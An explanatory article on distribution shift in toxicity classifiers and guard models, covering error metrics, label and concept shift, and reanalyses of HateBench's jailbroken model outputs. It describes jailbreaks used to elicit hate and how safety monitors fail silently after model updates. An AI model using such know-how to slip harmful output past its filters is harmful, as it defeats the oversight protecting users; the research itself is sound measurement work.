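# Do toxicity classifiers keep working when the language model changes? Distribution shift in content moderation and in the monitoring of frontier models

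## How a toxicity classifier works and what can change under it

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores text for hateful, abusive or otherwise harmful content. Online platforms run these classifiers on users' posts, and chatbot companies run them on users' prompts and the chatbot's answers. People label a collection of texts as harmful or harmless, and developers train a model on these examples. The classifier then scores texts that nobody has labelled. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build a classifier and the data it scores in use. One common cause is a change in the generator (whoever or whatever writes the text), for example to a different community of users or a new language model.

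OpenAI's free moderation service lets developers use a classifier with a language model newer than the classifier itself. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced a classifier built on the language model GPT-4o. More than two years later, OpenAI's guide for developers shows how to request an answer from GPT-6.2 Astra and scores from the moderation model in the same call. The classifier's data sheet, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), says its tests date from the original release and "do not cover more recent datasets or models". The classifier may work well on the newer model's answers, but those tests cannot show whether it does, because they predate the model.

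### From example texts to a running filter

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built an earlier version of this service. The first step is to collect texts, but harmful ones are rare. Among sampled prompts from OpenAI's users, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so 10,000 randomly drawn prompts would include about four involving self-harm and two containing hateful threats. The share of texts that are harmful is called the base rate.

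To find more undesired texts, the team ran its current classifier over a large sample of traffic. It then picked texts for labelling partly at random, partly from those with high scores, and partly from those scoring near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. This method, called active learning, turned up as many as 22 times more undesired texts. As a result, undesired texts make up a larger share of the training set than of the traffic, and harmful texts that the current classifier confidently scores as harmless can enter the set only through the random draw. For categories with hardly any examples, such as self-harm, the team prompted the language model GPT-3 to write some.

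People then label the texts under a written policy. OpenAI's policy counted derogatory stereotypes about a group as hateful, but not neutral mentions of the group or hateful remarks quoted to comment on them. It counted "I will kill you" as violence, although the same line may be harmless in a novel. When instructions are imprecise, labellers rely on their own judgement and label inconsistently, which gives the model conflicting examples. The team therefore held regular sessions on disputed cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. Auditors also rechecked samples chosen for suspected harm. Because nearly every text is harmless, the simple rate of agreement between labellers and auditors would have been misleadingly high.

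Training adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels. The model can learn any pattern that separates harmful from harmless examples, including patterns that have nothing to do with harm. Early versions of OpenAI's classifier scored the phrase "black women" on its own as hateful with high confidence. To correct this, the team added made-up sentences to the training data that applied the same insulting adjectives to groups of people (labelled hateful) and to objects such as a "black blanket" (labelled safe).

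Developers next test the classifier on labelled texts that they held back from training. Yin and Zubiaga (2021) point out in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* that this test assumes the training texts, the test texts and all future texts come from the same distribution. A good result therefore doesn't show that the classifier will work on text from a new language model.

The classifier outputs a number, usually between 0 and 1. Whoever deploys it chooses the threshold score at or above which it flags a text, and decides whether a flag leads to a block, a human review, or a warning to the account. The threshold then tends to stay the same even if the texts change. The classifier can also change while the threshold stays the same. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service and warns developers that their own rules that rely on its scores "may need recalibration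 over time".

### Measuring the errors

Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 labelled texts one of four scores, and the threshold is 0.5. The numbers are invented.

| Score | Harmful texts | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 56 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

The classifier flags the upper two rows, 24 texts in all. Four measures follow from that:

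- Recall, the share of harmful texts that it flags, is 16 of 20, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that it flags, is 8 of 80, or 10%.
- Precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, is 16 of 24, or 67%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.73.

Recall and the false-positive rate at the chosen threshold together make up the classifier's operating point.

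AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking instead and doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, and the harmful text scores higher in the equivalent of 1,460, which gives an AUROC of 0.91. Perfect ranking would give 1, and random scoring would give 0.5 on average.

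Calibration is how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. If the scores in the table were well-calibrated probabilities, 70% of the texts scored 0.7 would be harmful, but 10 of the 12 (83%) are. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of texts in its bin. The error for the four rows of the table is 9 percentage points, and Liu and colleagues treat anything above 10 as poor.

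Precision and F1 depend on the base rate, so comparing them across test sets with different base rates is misleading. If the same classifier, still with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, receives 1,000 texts of which 50 are harmful, it flags 40 of those and 95 harmless ones. Precision drops from 67% to 30% and F1 from 0.73 to 0.43, though the classifier hasn't changed. At the rate Markov and colleagues found for hateful threats, a million prompts would contain 170 of them, and the classifier would flag 136 of those along with about 100,000 harmless prompts. Operators of live filters therefore need false-positive rates far below 10%.

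### The same ranking with different errors

If every score in the table rises by 0.2, each harmful text keeps its place relative to each harmless one, so AUROC is still 0.91. The threshold is still 0.5, but the third row now reaches it, so the classifier flags 19 of the 20 harmful texts and 24 of the 80 harmless ones. Recall rises to 95%, the false-positive rate triples to 30%, and the calibration error, calculated row by row as before, grows from 9 points to 26. If every original score instead falls by 0.1, only the top row remains flagged. Recall falls to 50% and the false-positive rate to 2.5%, while AUROC is still 0.91.

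*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports failures of this sort after real model updates. In the paper, a filter "fails closed" when the share of harmless prompts it flags at least doubles, and "fails open" when that share falls to half or less. A developer who checks only AUROC will miss both kinds of failure.

If every score rises by 0.2, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 restores exactly the old flags without retraining. But if the scores of harmful and harmless texts come to overlap, no threshold can reliably separate them, because the classifier no longer consistently ranks harmful texts above harmless ones. Shire and Kim cite a demonstration on constructed scores by a researcher named Varshney, in which re-fitting the threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a uniform shift but less than half of the accuracy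 lost to a weakened signal. A fall in accuracy or F1 does not by itself show which of the two has happened.

### Changes in the texts, the proportions and the labels

Write x for what the classifier reads and y for the right label, harmful or harmless. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting a particular input together with a particular label. As Wong (2022), in *Distribution shift*, sets out, it splits in two ways:

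P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(x) is the distribution of texts the classifier receives, and P(y | x) is the probability that a given text is harmful. P(y) is the base rate of harmful texts, and P(x | y) describes what harmful and harmless texts look like. The standard types of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Markov and colleagues encountered it when classifiers trained on short public texts from sources such as Wikipedia and Twitter had to classify the much longer prompts in OpenAI's traffic.

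*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) defines label shift as a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays fixed. This would happen on a platform if the share of abusive posts tripled in the week of an election, but abusive and harmless posts each read the same as before.

In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same text gets a different label. For example, in 2024 OpenAI added a category for advice on wrongdoing, which covers phrases like "how to shoplift" that no earlier category covered.

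These definitions overlap. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that P(y | x) changes under label shift as well. Suppose a sentence is sometimes a joke between friends and sometimes a threat. If threats become more common overall, the sentence is more likely to be a threat, even though no policy or meaning has changed. This effect disappears only when the text alone determines the label. In that case, according to the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a shift can be both a label shift and a covariate shift.

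A new language model usually changes more than one factor. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Of the usable texts, 72% of those from GPT-3.5 were hateful, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4, and the wording also differed. Any comparison of a detector's F1 on the two models has to account for both differences.

Concept shift is the hardest kind of shift to notice. The textbook chapter describes a hypothetical case in which all labels flip overnight while the inputs stay the same, so no statistic computed from the inputs alone could reveal the change. A moderation team that monitors only incoming texts has the same problem whenever its policy changes, and it needs fresh labels to measure how the change affected its error rates.

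### What the classifier reads

The input x depends on the classifier. The best-known classifier that reads posts is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017 and will switch off at the end of 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective takes a short text and returns a score. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that it ignores who is speaking, to whom, and what came before, so an insult and a friendly use of the same word get the same score. It also reads only the first 501 characters. A new generator can affect this kind of classifier only through the text the generator produces.

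Guard models are language models that developers train or prompt to judge whether a user's request or a chatbot's answer is unsafe. To judge an answer, a guard model also reads the request, since "yes, two spoonfuls" could be cooking advice or dangerous advice depending on the question. Liu and colleagues explain how to get a score from a model that only produces words. The guard model assigns a raw number to each word it might write next. If u is the number for "unsafe" and s is the number for "safe", the probability of harm is exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s)), which ignores all other words. When a guard model judges an answer, its input x is the pair of request and answer, so replacing the chatbot changes part of x even if users keep asking the same questions.

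An activation probe is a small classifier, often linear, that takes a language model's internal activations as input instead of text. These activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt, so the probe is tied to that particular model. If the developer replaces the model, the input x changes for every prompt, even when the wording is identical, and the old probe receives activations from a network it wasn't trained on.

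### Three uses, and the cost of a silent failure

Shen and colleagues list three uses of such classifiers around language models: filtering training data, assessing a model's safety, and catching harmful content while people talk to the model. In all three, failures go unnoticed because the classifier keeps returning scores and nobody has the correct labels at hand to check them against.

In filtering, a developer scores a large collection of text with the classifier and removes whatever it flags before training begins. Errors at this stage are hard to trace later. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective flags African-American English and the language of LGBTQIA+ communities too often, so filtering with it removes a disproportionate amount of these groups' writing and leaves the model worse at understanding them. Toxic text that the classifier misses stays in the training data. If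 the developer then grades the model with the same classifier, they cannot tell from the grade what the filter removed.

When a developer scores a model before release, the comparison with other models can be false. In the clearest documented case, the classifier changed while the texts stayed the same. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers, and researchers later rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of test prompts. As Hartmann and colleagues recount, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. The same rescoring changed the ranking of the 37 language models in the toxicity test of HELM, a standard benchmark suite. Many studies had also used an ad hoc score threshold, such as 0.7, to label text as toxic, often without reporting the threshold. Comparisons can also mislead when the classifier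 stays fixed and the language models change. A new model may look safer than its predecessor only because it phrases harmful content in ways that score lower.

When a classifier filters live traffic, any toxic text it misses reaches someone, so *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes recall on toxic content its main safety objective. False positives also matter at scale. If the false-positive rate of a chatbot's filter rises from 1% to 5%, the filter stops 40,000 more of every million harmless requests. OpenAI warns that even a refusal may trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content the chatbot is refusing to provide. A new model that explains its refusals at greater length could therefore raise the number of flags without producing any more harm, and an operator who sees only the count cannot tell this from a real increase in abuse.

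## Why classifiers trained on human posts fail on other human posts

Toxicity classifiers failed on unfamiliar text long before chatbots were common. Researchers usually show this by training a hate speech detector (a toxicity classifier limited to attacks on identity groups) on one labelled collection of posts and testing it on another. Yin and Zubiaga reviewed such tests from 2018 to 2020. Detectors that did well on held-back posts from their own collection often lost about 30 points of macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts) on a different collection. Detectors built on BERT, then the most popular language model for the task, lost between 2 and 30 points. Part of the measured loss arose because two of the best-known detectors had inflated original scores. The developers of one had extracted features from the training and test posts together, and those of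 the other had duplicated rare posts before splitting the data.

Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, ran a larger comparison with 13 datasets. One detector, trained on a dataset of sexist tweets, scored a macro F1 of 87% on that dataset and 52% on a second dataset that was also mostly about sexism. A detector that never flags anything would score 43% on the second dataset. The trained detector's error rates must have been higher on the second dataset, because its larger share of hateful tweets (24% against 10%) would otherwise have raised the score slightly.

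### Slurs and identity words

If nearly every training post with a slur is hateful, a classifier can learn to predict the label from the slur alone. The same can happen with words such as "gay" when the training posts use them mostly in abuse. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. This shortcut causes few errors on test posts that researchers collected in the same way as the training posts.

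A classifier trained on one dataset can produce false positives on other posts. Antypas and Camacho-Collados give the example of a birthday tweet that affectionately calls a friend a "b\*tch". A detector trained on a single dataset, which its creators had collected with lists of hateful words, labelled the tweet sexist, but the same model trained on all the datasets did not.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested hate speech detectors on 240,000 human-labeled tweets drawn at random from one day in September 2022. The tweets formed twelve samples, covering eight languages and four countries whose users tweet mainly in English. Among the 50 tweets that the best detector scored highest in each sample, 32% on average contained insults or swearing but attacked no identity group.

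Classifiers that rely on this shortcut also miss hate that avoids the familiar words. One study in Yin and Zubiaga's review found rare or unknown words in 43% of the abusive tweets that detectors missed. Some users replace slurs with everyday words such as "Skype" or "banana". Adding these to a list of banned words doesn't work well because most posts use them in their ordinary sense.

### Datasets that define hate differently

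Yin and Zubiaga compared the labelling instructions for the most-used datasets. In a 2016 dataset, using a racist or sexist slur was enough to make a tweet hateful. In another, from 2017, an offensive word did not necessarily make a tweet hate speech. A third, from 2019, covered only attacks on women and immigrants, so labellers had to put an attack on disabled people in the same class as harmless posts. A detector that reproduced one of these policies perfectly would still make errors when judged by the others, and moving its threshold would not remove those errors.

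The effect can be large. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test of Perspective on tweets by members of the US Congress, which people had labelled for political incivility. No threshold gave an F1 above 0.33. Perspective was built to score toxicity, not incivility, and Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is uncivil or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion. Even Perspective's own labellers followed a looser rule, which counted a comment as toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away.

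Some evidence suggests that matching definitions help. On Nigerian tweets, Tonneau and colleagues found that an open-source detector beat Perspective by 31% to 9% in average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. In India and the United States, Perspective did better than the open-source detectors. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that the Nigerian detector benefited because their labelling instructions drew on the definition used to train it. But it had also been trained on Nigerian tweets, and the Nigerian sample contained only about 60 hateful tweets.

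### Too few topics and authors

Because random sampling finds so little hate, researchers built these datasets by searching for slurs, hashtags or known abusers. According to Yin and Zubiaga, two users wrote 65% of the hateful tweets in the 2016 dataset, and tweets by both appear in the training and the test data, so a detector can score well by recognising how those two people write. The same dataset includes sexist tweets about female football commentators, and "football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with hate.

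Kulkarni, Masud and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Hate Speech Benchmarks*, measured how the way posts are collected affects how hard hate speech is to detect. They compared the word frequencies of hateful and neutral posts using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.347 for the 2017 dataset, whose creators had searched for slurs, and 0.118 for a new dataset that they collected by topic, such as Brexit. Hateful and neutral posts about the same subject share most of their vocabulary, and a detector trained on the results of slur searches has seen few examples of this kind.

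Narrow sampling also leaves out whole groups of victims. Tonneau and colleagues found that political groups were the target of up to 66% of hate (in the German sample), but academic datasets seldom cover political hate. Across the twelve samples, detectors did better where the targets in existing datasets more closely matched the targets on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data made no significant difference. However, twelve samples is a small number, and India, where detection worked best, also had the largest share of hateful tweets, which by itself raises average precision.

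### New words, events and targets

Even a broad dataset becomes outdated. Antypas and Camacho-Collados used a test set of 767 tweets about East Asians during the COVID-19 pandemic, 746 of them hateful. The best detectors trained on any other single dataset scored below 20% macro F1 on it, so they missed most of the hateful tweets. Detectors trained on all the datasets scored between 49% and 68%, but their training data included tweets from the same pandemic collection.

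In *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested commercial classifiers on tweets about the pandemic, the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and the Russian invasion of Ukraine. These events brought new insults such as "maskhole" and new targets such as people who refused to wear masks. Perspective found 31% of the hateful tweets, and three other tools found between 15% and 21%.

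Perspective's precision was 49% in a labelled set where 41% of tweets were hateful. If the test used the whole set, Perspective flagged about 23% of the harmless tweets and only 31% of the hateful ones. Because those rates are so close, a lower threshold would probably have added nearly as many false alarms as correct flags. The study did not test the tools on older hateful posts labelled under the same rules, so its results cannot separate the effect of new events from the effect of a different definition of hate.

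Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, trained ten language models on tweets from before a cut-off date and tested them on later tweets. They then trained the same models on equally large samples that included tweets from the test period, and tested them on other tweets from that period. The difference between the two results shows how much performance drops when the models are trained only on older tweets.

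Of the five tasks tested, hate speech detection lost the most, 4.5 points of accuracy on average. Recognising names in tweets lost 2.4 points, and judging whether a tweet was positive or negative lost nothing. All ten models had been trained on general text from the test period before they were trained on these tasks, so exposure to newer unlabelled text did not prevent the loss.

Hateful tweets were more common in the newer training samples than in the old ones, so the models could have improved for that reason alone. To control for this, Ushio and Camacho-Collados removed tweets from the newer samples until the share of hateful tweets matched. The average relative gain from newer examples then fell from 5.2% to 3.1%, and for two of the ten models it became a small loss. The difference in proportions therefore explained some of the apparent effect of time, but probably not all. Removing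 tweets also left less training data, which may have made the remaining gain look smaller than it was.

In this experiment, the training tweets end on 3 March 2015, and the test tweets come from the following eleven days. Some of the tweets that every model got wrong with old examples and right with newer ones were insults aimed at contestants on the television show *My Kitchen Rules*. The tweets come from the 2016 dataset in which two users wrote most of the hate, so newer examples may have helped partly by showing the models more tweets from those two users.

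### A different share of hateful posts

The models in these studies are now outdated, but the problem of proportions returns in newer work. *HALTT* (2026), which presents a lexicon of hateful terms covering more than a century, reports that earlier research consistently found sharp drops in performance on posts far in time from the training data. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) seem to confirm this in *Hatevolution*. They tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. For most models, F1 fell over the years on hateful posts and rose on harmless ones. For example, the open language model mT0-large's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.50 to 0.38. They attribute the decline to outdated associations, such as treating "gammon" as a kind of ham when it has become a political insult.

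Their own results suggest a different explanation. One of the models, FLAN-T5-small, evidently called every post harmless. If p is the share of harmless posts, such a model has a precision of p and a recall of 1 on the harmless class, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). Its F1 scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 imply that the share of hateful posts in the test data, 1 − p, fell from about 50% to 29%.

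The error rates can be calculated from these shares and the F1 scores. In both years, mT0-large caught 49% of the hateful posts and flagged 44% of the harmless ones, so it was a poor detector but didn't get worse. For GPT-4o, the best model in the test, recall stayed at 81% while the false-positive rate rose from 31% to 36%. GPT-4o did get worse, but by much less than the fall in its F1 on hateful posts, from 0.76 to 0.60, suggests.

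In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing 341 pairs of sentences. The second sentence in each pair was the first with one word swapped for a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", that kept the meaning the same. Six of the 20 models classified the two sentences differently in more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9% and Perspective in 3%. New vocabulary alone can change a classifier's output. But by the same calculation as before, about 94% of the sentences were harmless, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often classifiers miss hate.

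The most striking gap between laboratory and real-world results also depends heavily on the share of posts that are hateful. Tonneau and colleagues found an average precision of 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on their random day of Twitter, where 0.7% of tweets were hateful. In the combined datasets of Antypas and Camacho-Collados, a third of the tweets are hateful. A detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would have a precision of 80% on those datasets and 5% on the random day.

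The detectors do better on a measure that depends less on the share of hate. Tonneau and colleagues calculated that moderators who reviewed the highest-scored 10% of tweets would find between 70% and 90% of the hateful ones in most languages and countries, though only 40% in Turkish. Most of these detectors could still rank hateful tweets above most harmless ones, but not well enough to remove posts automatically when so few are hateful.

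The same problem affects how people read individual scores. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic. Even if a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity in that set, the same score would mean about a 6% chance on a platform where 0.7% of posts are toxic.

### When the classifier changes and the text does not

Scores for the same text can also change over time. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports the rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts that Hartmann and colleagues describe. The dataset consists of about 100,000 web sentences, each split into an opening (the prompt) and a continuation. Its creators scored it with Perspective before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues rescored it in February 2023.

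They report a 49% decrease in the number of prompts with a toxicity score above 0.5, but the counts in their table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a decrease of 46%. The average score fell by 34%. The 49% figure does not measure the toxicity of any language model.

Some scores fell and others rose. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for the opening of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11, while a prompt containing a common obscenity rose from 0.11 to 0.89. These changes look like corrections, and the newer version of Perspective may well have been the better classifier. But the ranking of the texts also changed, so no adjustment of the threshold could make the old and new scores equivalent.

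The ranking of language models in HELM also changed when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models' stored answers in April 2023, although the benchmark had been active for only about six months. The main measure, the share of a model's answers that Perspective classed as toxic, changed for 13 models, which altered 24 places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place, where first is least toxic, because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0% for the same answers. A new method for making models less toxic can gain an unearned advantage in the same way if its developers score it with the current Perspective and copy older results for its competitors.

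Users could not prevent this, since Jigsaw offered no access to earlier versions and said it could not announce every update. Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but it closes at the end of the month, and users will not be able to rescore anything after that. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access after February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can keep studying those scores, but they will not be able to score a new model's answers on the same scale.

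### Which of these causes a new generator could trigger

Narrow sampling and reliance on slurs are weaknesses in the classifier that stay hidden until the texts shift. The table sorts each cause by the kind of shift involved, though real cases often mix several kinds.

| Cause of failure | Kind of shift | Could a new generator trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on slurs and identity words | Covariate | Yes, if it writes hate without slurs, or mentions identity groups more often in harmless text |
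| Narrow range of topics and authors | Covariate | Yes, if its style or subjects differ from those in the training data |
| New words, events and targets | Covariate | Yes, if it learned from more recent text |
| Old words with new meanings | Concept | Not by itself, though it may use a new meaning that the classifier hasn't learned |
| Different definitions of hate | Concept | No, unless the operator changes the policy at the same time |
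| Changed share of hateful texts | Label | Yes, for example if it refuses harmful requests more often |
| Retrained classifier | None, since the texts and the right labels stay the same | No, unless the operator replaces both together |

The dataset in which two people wrote most of the hateful posts is the closest parallel to a change of language model. A model's output is like the work of one prolific author, so a classifier trained on it may learn that model's style along with the signs of harm.

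## How hate speech detectors perform when a different model writes the text

Shen and colleagues built HateBench to test existing hate speech detectors on 7,838 texts by six language models. They report that detectors perform worse on text from newer models. Perspective's F1, for example, fell from 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 to 0.621 on text from GPT-4, and the F1 of OpenAI's moderation model fell from 0.905 to 0.658. Perspective still flagged nearly all of the hateful GPT-4 texts, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

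### How HateBench works

Shen and colleagues used six short prompts about identity groups. Three asked for something toxic, harmful or negative, two asked for something good or positive, and one just asked for "something". The team filled in each prompt with 34 groups, defined by race, religion, citizenship status, gender, sexual orientation or disability. They sent every resulting prompt three times to each of six models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the smaller open models Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT. Most of these models tend to refuse plain requests for hate, so the team also sent each prompt inside each of two jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safety training. They collected 11,016 answers in total.

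Three of the researchers labelled the answers using the United Nations' definition of hate speech. Two read each answer, and the third joined in when they disagreed. Removing 3,178 refusals left 3,641 hateful and 4,197 harmless texts. The jailbreaks had produced 91% of the hateful ones. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement, the labellers reached 0.96 for GPT-4's texts but 0.61 for OPT's, so OPT's labels are the least certain.

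The team then ran eight detectors on these texts: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation model and six open-source detectors. The open-source detectors were trained mostly on human-written text, such as tweets and Wikipedia comments. One of these, Antypas and Camacho-Collados's TweetHate, was trained on 13 collections of tweets. Another, Meta's LFTW, was trained on examples that people had written or altered to make earlier versions of the detector misclassify them.

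The table gives the macro-averaged F1 of the four detectors that did best overall.

| Who wrote the text | Share hateful | Perspective | OpenAI moderation | LFTW | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 62% | 0.885 | 0.909 | 0.892 | 0.949 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 0.878 | 0.905 | 0.844 | 0.840 |
| Baichuan2 | 45% | 0.855 | 0.899 | 0.895 | 0.917 |
| Dolly2 | 36% | 0.809 | 0.852 | 0.784 | 0.787 |
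| OPT | 27% | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.687 | 0.731 |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 0.621 | 0.658 | 0.710 | 0.824 |
| People | not reported | 0.679 | 0.632 | 0.660 | 0.742 |

TweetHate's score fell by only 0.016 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so not every detector had a large drop. The share of hateful text (second column) may also complicate the comparison, because for all four detectors, the three lowest scores on model-written text come from the three models with the smallest shares.

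### How much of the fall comes from the proportions

F1 can fall even when a detector's error rates stay the same. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hateful texts and flags 30% of harmless ones, whichever model wrote them. In 1,000 texts with GPT-3.5's proportions, it catches 648 of the 720 hateful texts and flags 84 of the 280 harmless ones. With GPT-4's proportions, it catches 279 of the 310 hateful texts and flags 207 of the 690 harmless ones.

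| Invented detector | GPT-3.5's proportions | GPT-4's proportions |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on hateful texts | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| F1 on harmless texts | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Macro-averaged F1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The F1 on hateful texts drops by 0.19 even though the detector hasn't changed. The macro average drops by only 0.05, because the F1 on harmless texts rises as they become more common. Shen and colleagues chose the macro average, which is less sensitive to the proportion of harmless texts but still depends on it.

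The paper also reports that Perspective classified 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts correctly but only 46.3% of GPT-4's, so its false-positive rate rose from 18.5% to 53.7%. This is much stronger evidence of a real decline than the F1 score because the false-positive rate does not depend on the proportions of hateful and harmless texts.

Perspective's recall was about 94% on GPT-3.5's texts and 98% on GPT-4's, calculated from the false-positive rate, the macro-averaged F1 and the numbers of hateful and non-hateful texts. If Perspective had kept its GPT-3.5 error rates, its macro-averaged F1 on GPT-4's texts would have been 0.84 instead of 0.621. The different proportions of hateful and non-hateful texts therefore explain about 0.04 of the total fall of 0.26, and the extra false positives explain the rest.

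Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors probably cannot identify hate speech from models with better writing ability and a larger vocabulary. However, Perspective missed a smaller share of GPT-4's hateful texts than of GPT-3.5's. An operator using a filter with Perspective's error rates on GPT-4 would let little hate through but block half of the harmless answers about minority groups.

Perspective's recall and false-positive rate both rose, so its scores may simply have shifted upward, which a higher threshold would correct. But it may also be worse at ranking hateful texts above non-hateful ones when GPT-4 writes them. AUROC on GPT-4's texts alone would help show whether it is, but Shen and colleagues report only measures that depend on a threshold.

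### Why harmless text from GPT-4 looked hateful

Shen and colleagues found profanity in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and give this as one of two main reasons for the fall in detector performance. The increase in profanity is consistent with the rise in false positives. Tonneau and colleagues looked at the highest-scored tweets and found that detectors also mistake harmless profanity for hate speech in posts written by people.

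The experiment itself may have caused the swearing, though, because one of the two jailbreaks tells the model to play a chatbot that swears several times in every sentence. GPT-4 seems to have often sworn as instructed without writing anything hateful, whereas GPT-3.5 more often did both. If so, the detectors failed on profane praise of minority groups, which few users would request. The published results don't separate GPT-4's jailbroken answers from its ordinary ones, so they can't show whether its ordinary writing causes the same false alarms.

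Shen and colleagues' second reason is that GPT-4's texts are harder to read, less natural and more varied in vocabulary than GPT-3.5's. They score 12.4 on the Coleman–Liau index, which estimates the school grade needed to understand a text, compared with 10.0 for GPT-3.5. Their perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the wording, is 46.8, compared with 37.5. Their type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, is 0.123, compared with 0.100.

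The last of these comparisons is weak. Ratios this low must come from pooling many texts, and the ratio tends to fall as a pool grows because common words repeat. The GPT-3.5 pool is much larger, so its ratio would be lower even if both models had equally rich vocabularies. The other two differences are harder to dismiss, but the study doesn't test whether difficult or unexpected wording causes errors.

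Shen and colleagues also plotted the texts by similarity and found that GPT-4's were further from human writing than the other models' texts. They suggest that this could explain the lower scores. But if distance from human writing were the main problem, detectors should do best on text by people, and seven of the eight, all but Perspective, did worse on human comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube than on GPT-4's texts.

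Changing the author can also change which groups a detector performs poorly on. On the human comments, Perspective's F1 was higher for texts about bisexual, gay and lesbian people (0.80 to 0.85) than for texts about straight people (0.76). On model-written text, it was lower for the first three groups (0.67 to 0.75) than for straight people (0.83). The exact gaps are uncertain because there are only about 230 model-written texts per group and the share of hateful texts may differ between groups. Still, a developer who tested Perspective only on human comments would not have known that it does worst on model-written text about gay people.

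### The replication and its missing hate

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. They rescored the original texts and generated new ones by running the same prompts and jailbreaks on the six original models and three others: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, and Mistral-Instruct. Of the 16,524 new answers, 5,054 were hateful, 5,899 harmless and 5,571 refusals.

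None of the hateful answers came from GPT-4, GPT-OSS or GPT-5-nano:

| Model | Hateful | Harmless | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 455 | 338 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 699 | 1,137 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 315 | 1,521 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | 316 | 1,520 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 1,253 | 577 | 6 |

The earlier study had collected 321 hateful texts from GPT-4. By the time of the replication, neither jailbreak worked on the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI then offered, and only one still worked on GPT-3.5.

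Without hateful texts from these three models, a detector's recall on them cannot be measured. F1 on hateful texts is also uninformative, because it is zero whether the detector flags one harmless text or all of them. The false-positive rate could still be measured on the 1,330 harmless texts, but Becker and colleagues report results for the new set only as a whole. They nevertheless conclude that detectors do significantly worse on newer models "such as GPT4 or GPT5" than on GPT-3.5. Their published results support this only for GPT-4, and those results come from the original study's texts.

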